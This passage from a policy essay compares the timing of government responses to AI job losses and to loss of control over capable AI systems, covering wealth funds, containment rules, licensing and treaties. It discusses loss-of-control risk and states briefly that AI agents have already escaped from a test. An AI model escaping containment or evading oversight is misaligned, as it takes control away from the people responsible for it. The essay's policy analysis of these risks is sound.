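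The best compromise is probably to create the fund now with a small stake and set a trigger for enlarging it, such as labour's share of output staying five percentage points below its long-run average for three years. A small stake also limits the government's conflict of interest when it regulates the same companies. But a later parliament controlled by those companies' allies could cancel the trigger, so this plan protects better against a slow fall in wages than a fast one.

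### Why loss of control needs a different order

Every step for jobs relies on helping people after the harm appears. A benefit that comes a year late is worse than a prompt one, but it still pays the rent. If people lost control of a highly capable AI system, there might be no government able to send the money. The order of instruments therefore changes:

| | Jobs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
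| **First** | Measure the effects and support people without work | Contain and secure the systems that laboratories are testing |
| **Meanwhile** | Draft tax and insurance reforms | Develop tests, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries |
| **When a trigger is met** | Start the reforms and enlarge the wealth fund | Stop training or release until the protections are ready |
| **After serious harm** | Compensate people and correct the policy | Possibly nothing |

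Monitoring harm after it happens, such as through employment figures, is good enough when people can still repair the damage. For loss of control, inspectors need to find out what a model could do before it does it. Years without a disaster are only weak reassurance, because the systems in those years were less capable. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's models, for example, rested mainly on their limited abilities, which are increasing.

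The consequences of delay also differ. If France waits a year to support young jobseekers, up to 75,000 more people may go without help. Waiting a year to regulate dangerous AI experiments would most likely cause no harm, but there is a small chance it would cause enormous harm. Politicians can easily defend the second delay afterwards, since in most cases nothing will have gone wrong.

This also weakens the case for the table's "prepare" score for licensing, which means waiting for better safety tests. Someone who thinks loss of control could happen within the four years it takes to build a licensing authority should want a cruder rule sooner, such as a ban on testing the most capable agents on computers connected to the internet. They should also accept that some of its restrictions will turn out to be unnecessary.

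Many experts would not give this danger such priority. When Ojanen and colleagues asked 22 experts to choose up to three of the most prominent risks for democratic societies, 12 chose the concentration of power in AI companies and only five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. Because the question was about democracy, it may have drawn attention away from physical catastrophe. Containment rules are a reasonable policy whether or not one prioritizes this danger, because they are a small burden compared with a pause and would also protect companies such as Hugging Face from ordinary hacking.

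Countries can also deal with AI's effects on jobs mostly on their own. Canada can support its young people whatever China does, but a Canadian pause on frontier AI would do little about a system that an American company was training. Preparing for loss of control therefore has to include diplomacy from the start, although the resulting treaty will probably be the last instrument in place.

### Common mismatches

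The most dangerous mistake is to rely on an instrument that will take effect too late for the risk it addresses. For example, a treaty on containing AI agents may take ten years, and agents have already escaped from a test. A national rule could apply to laboratories within about a year, and diplomats could use it as a draft for the treaty.

Governments can also respond to temporary problems with permanent rules. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% before November 2022 to 1.9% in 2026. CityNews reported that the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic, so the low rate may be temporary. A permanent tax on AI coding tools could still be discouraging useful software long after the job market had recovered. A hiring subsidy that ends after three years would be safer, because parliament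 would have to look at new evidence before renewing it.

The reverse mistake is to use a temporary remedy for a lasting change. If a translator's skills will never again earn what they did, two years of wage insurance would only delay the loss. Similarly, a six-month pause in training doesn't help if the safety problem takes five years to solve.

Revenue from AI can also arrive at the wrong time. Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that investment, technical ability, productivity and governance may develop at different speeds, and that governments may respond too late to change arrangements that have become locked in. A treasury that promises generous benefits because AI companies' share prices are high could face this problem, since the productivity gains might come ten years later or mostly in other countries. Taxing profits as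 companies earn them is safer than basing spending on the profits investors expect.

Some mismatches come from using a remedy for limited harms against far-reaching ones, such as relying mainly on liability to prevent a catastrophe. Using heavy instruments against limited harms is also wasteful. If a government required a licence for every shop's chatbot, inspectors would spend their time on chatbots that misstate refund policies instead of on the few laboratories testing systems that could break into other companies' computers.
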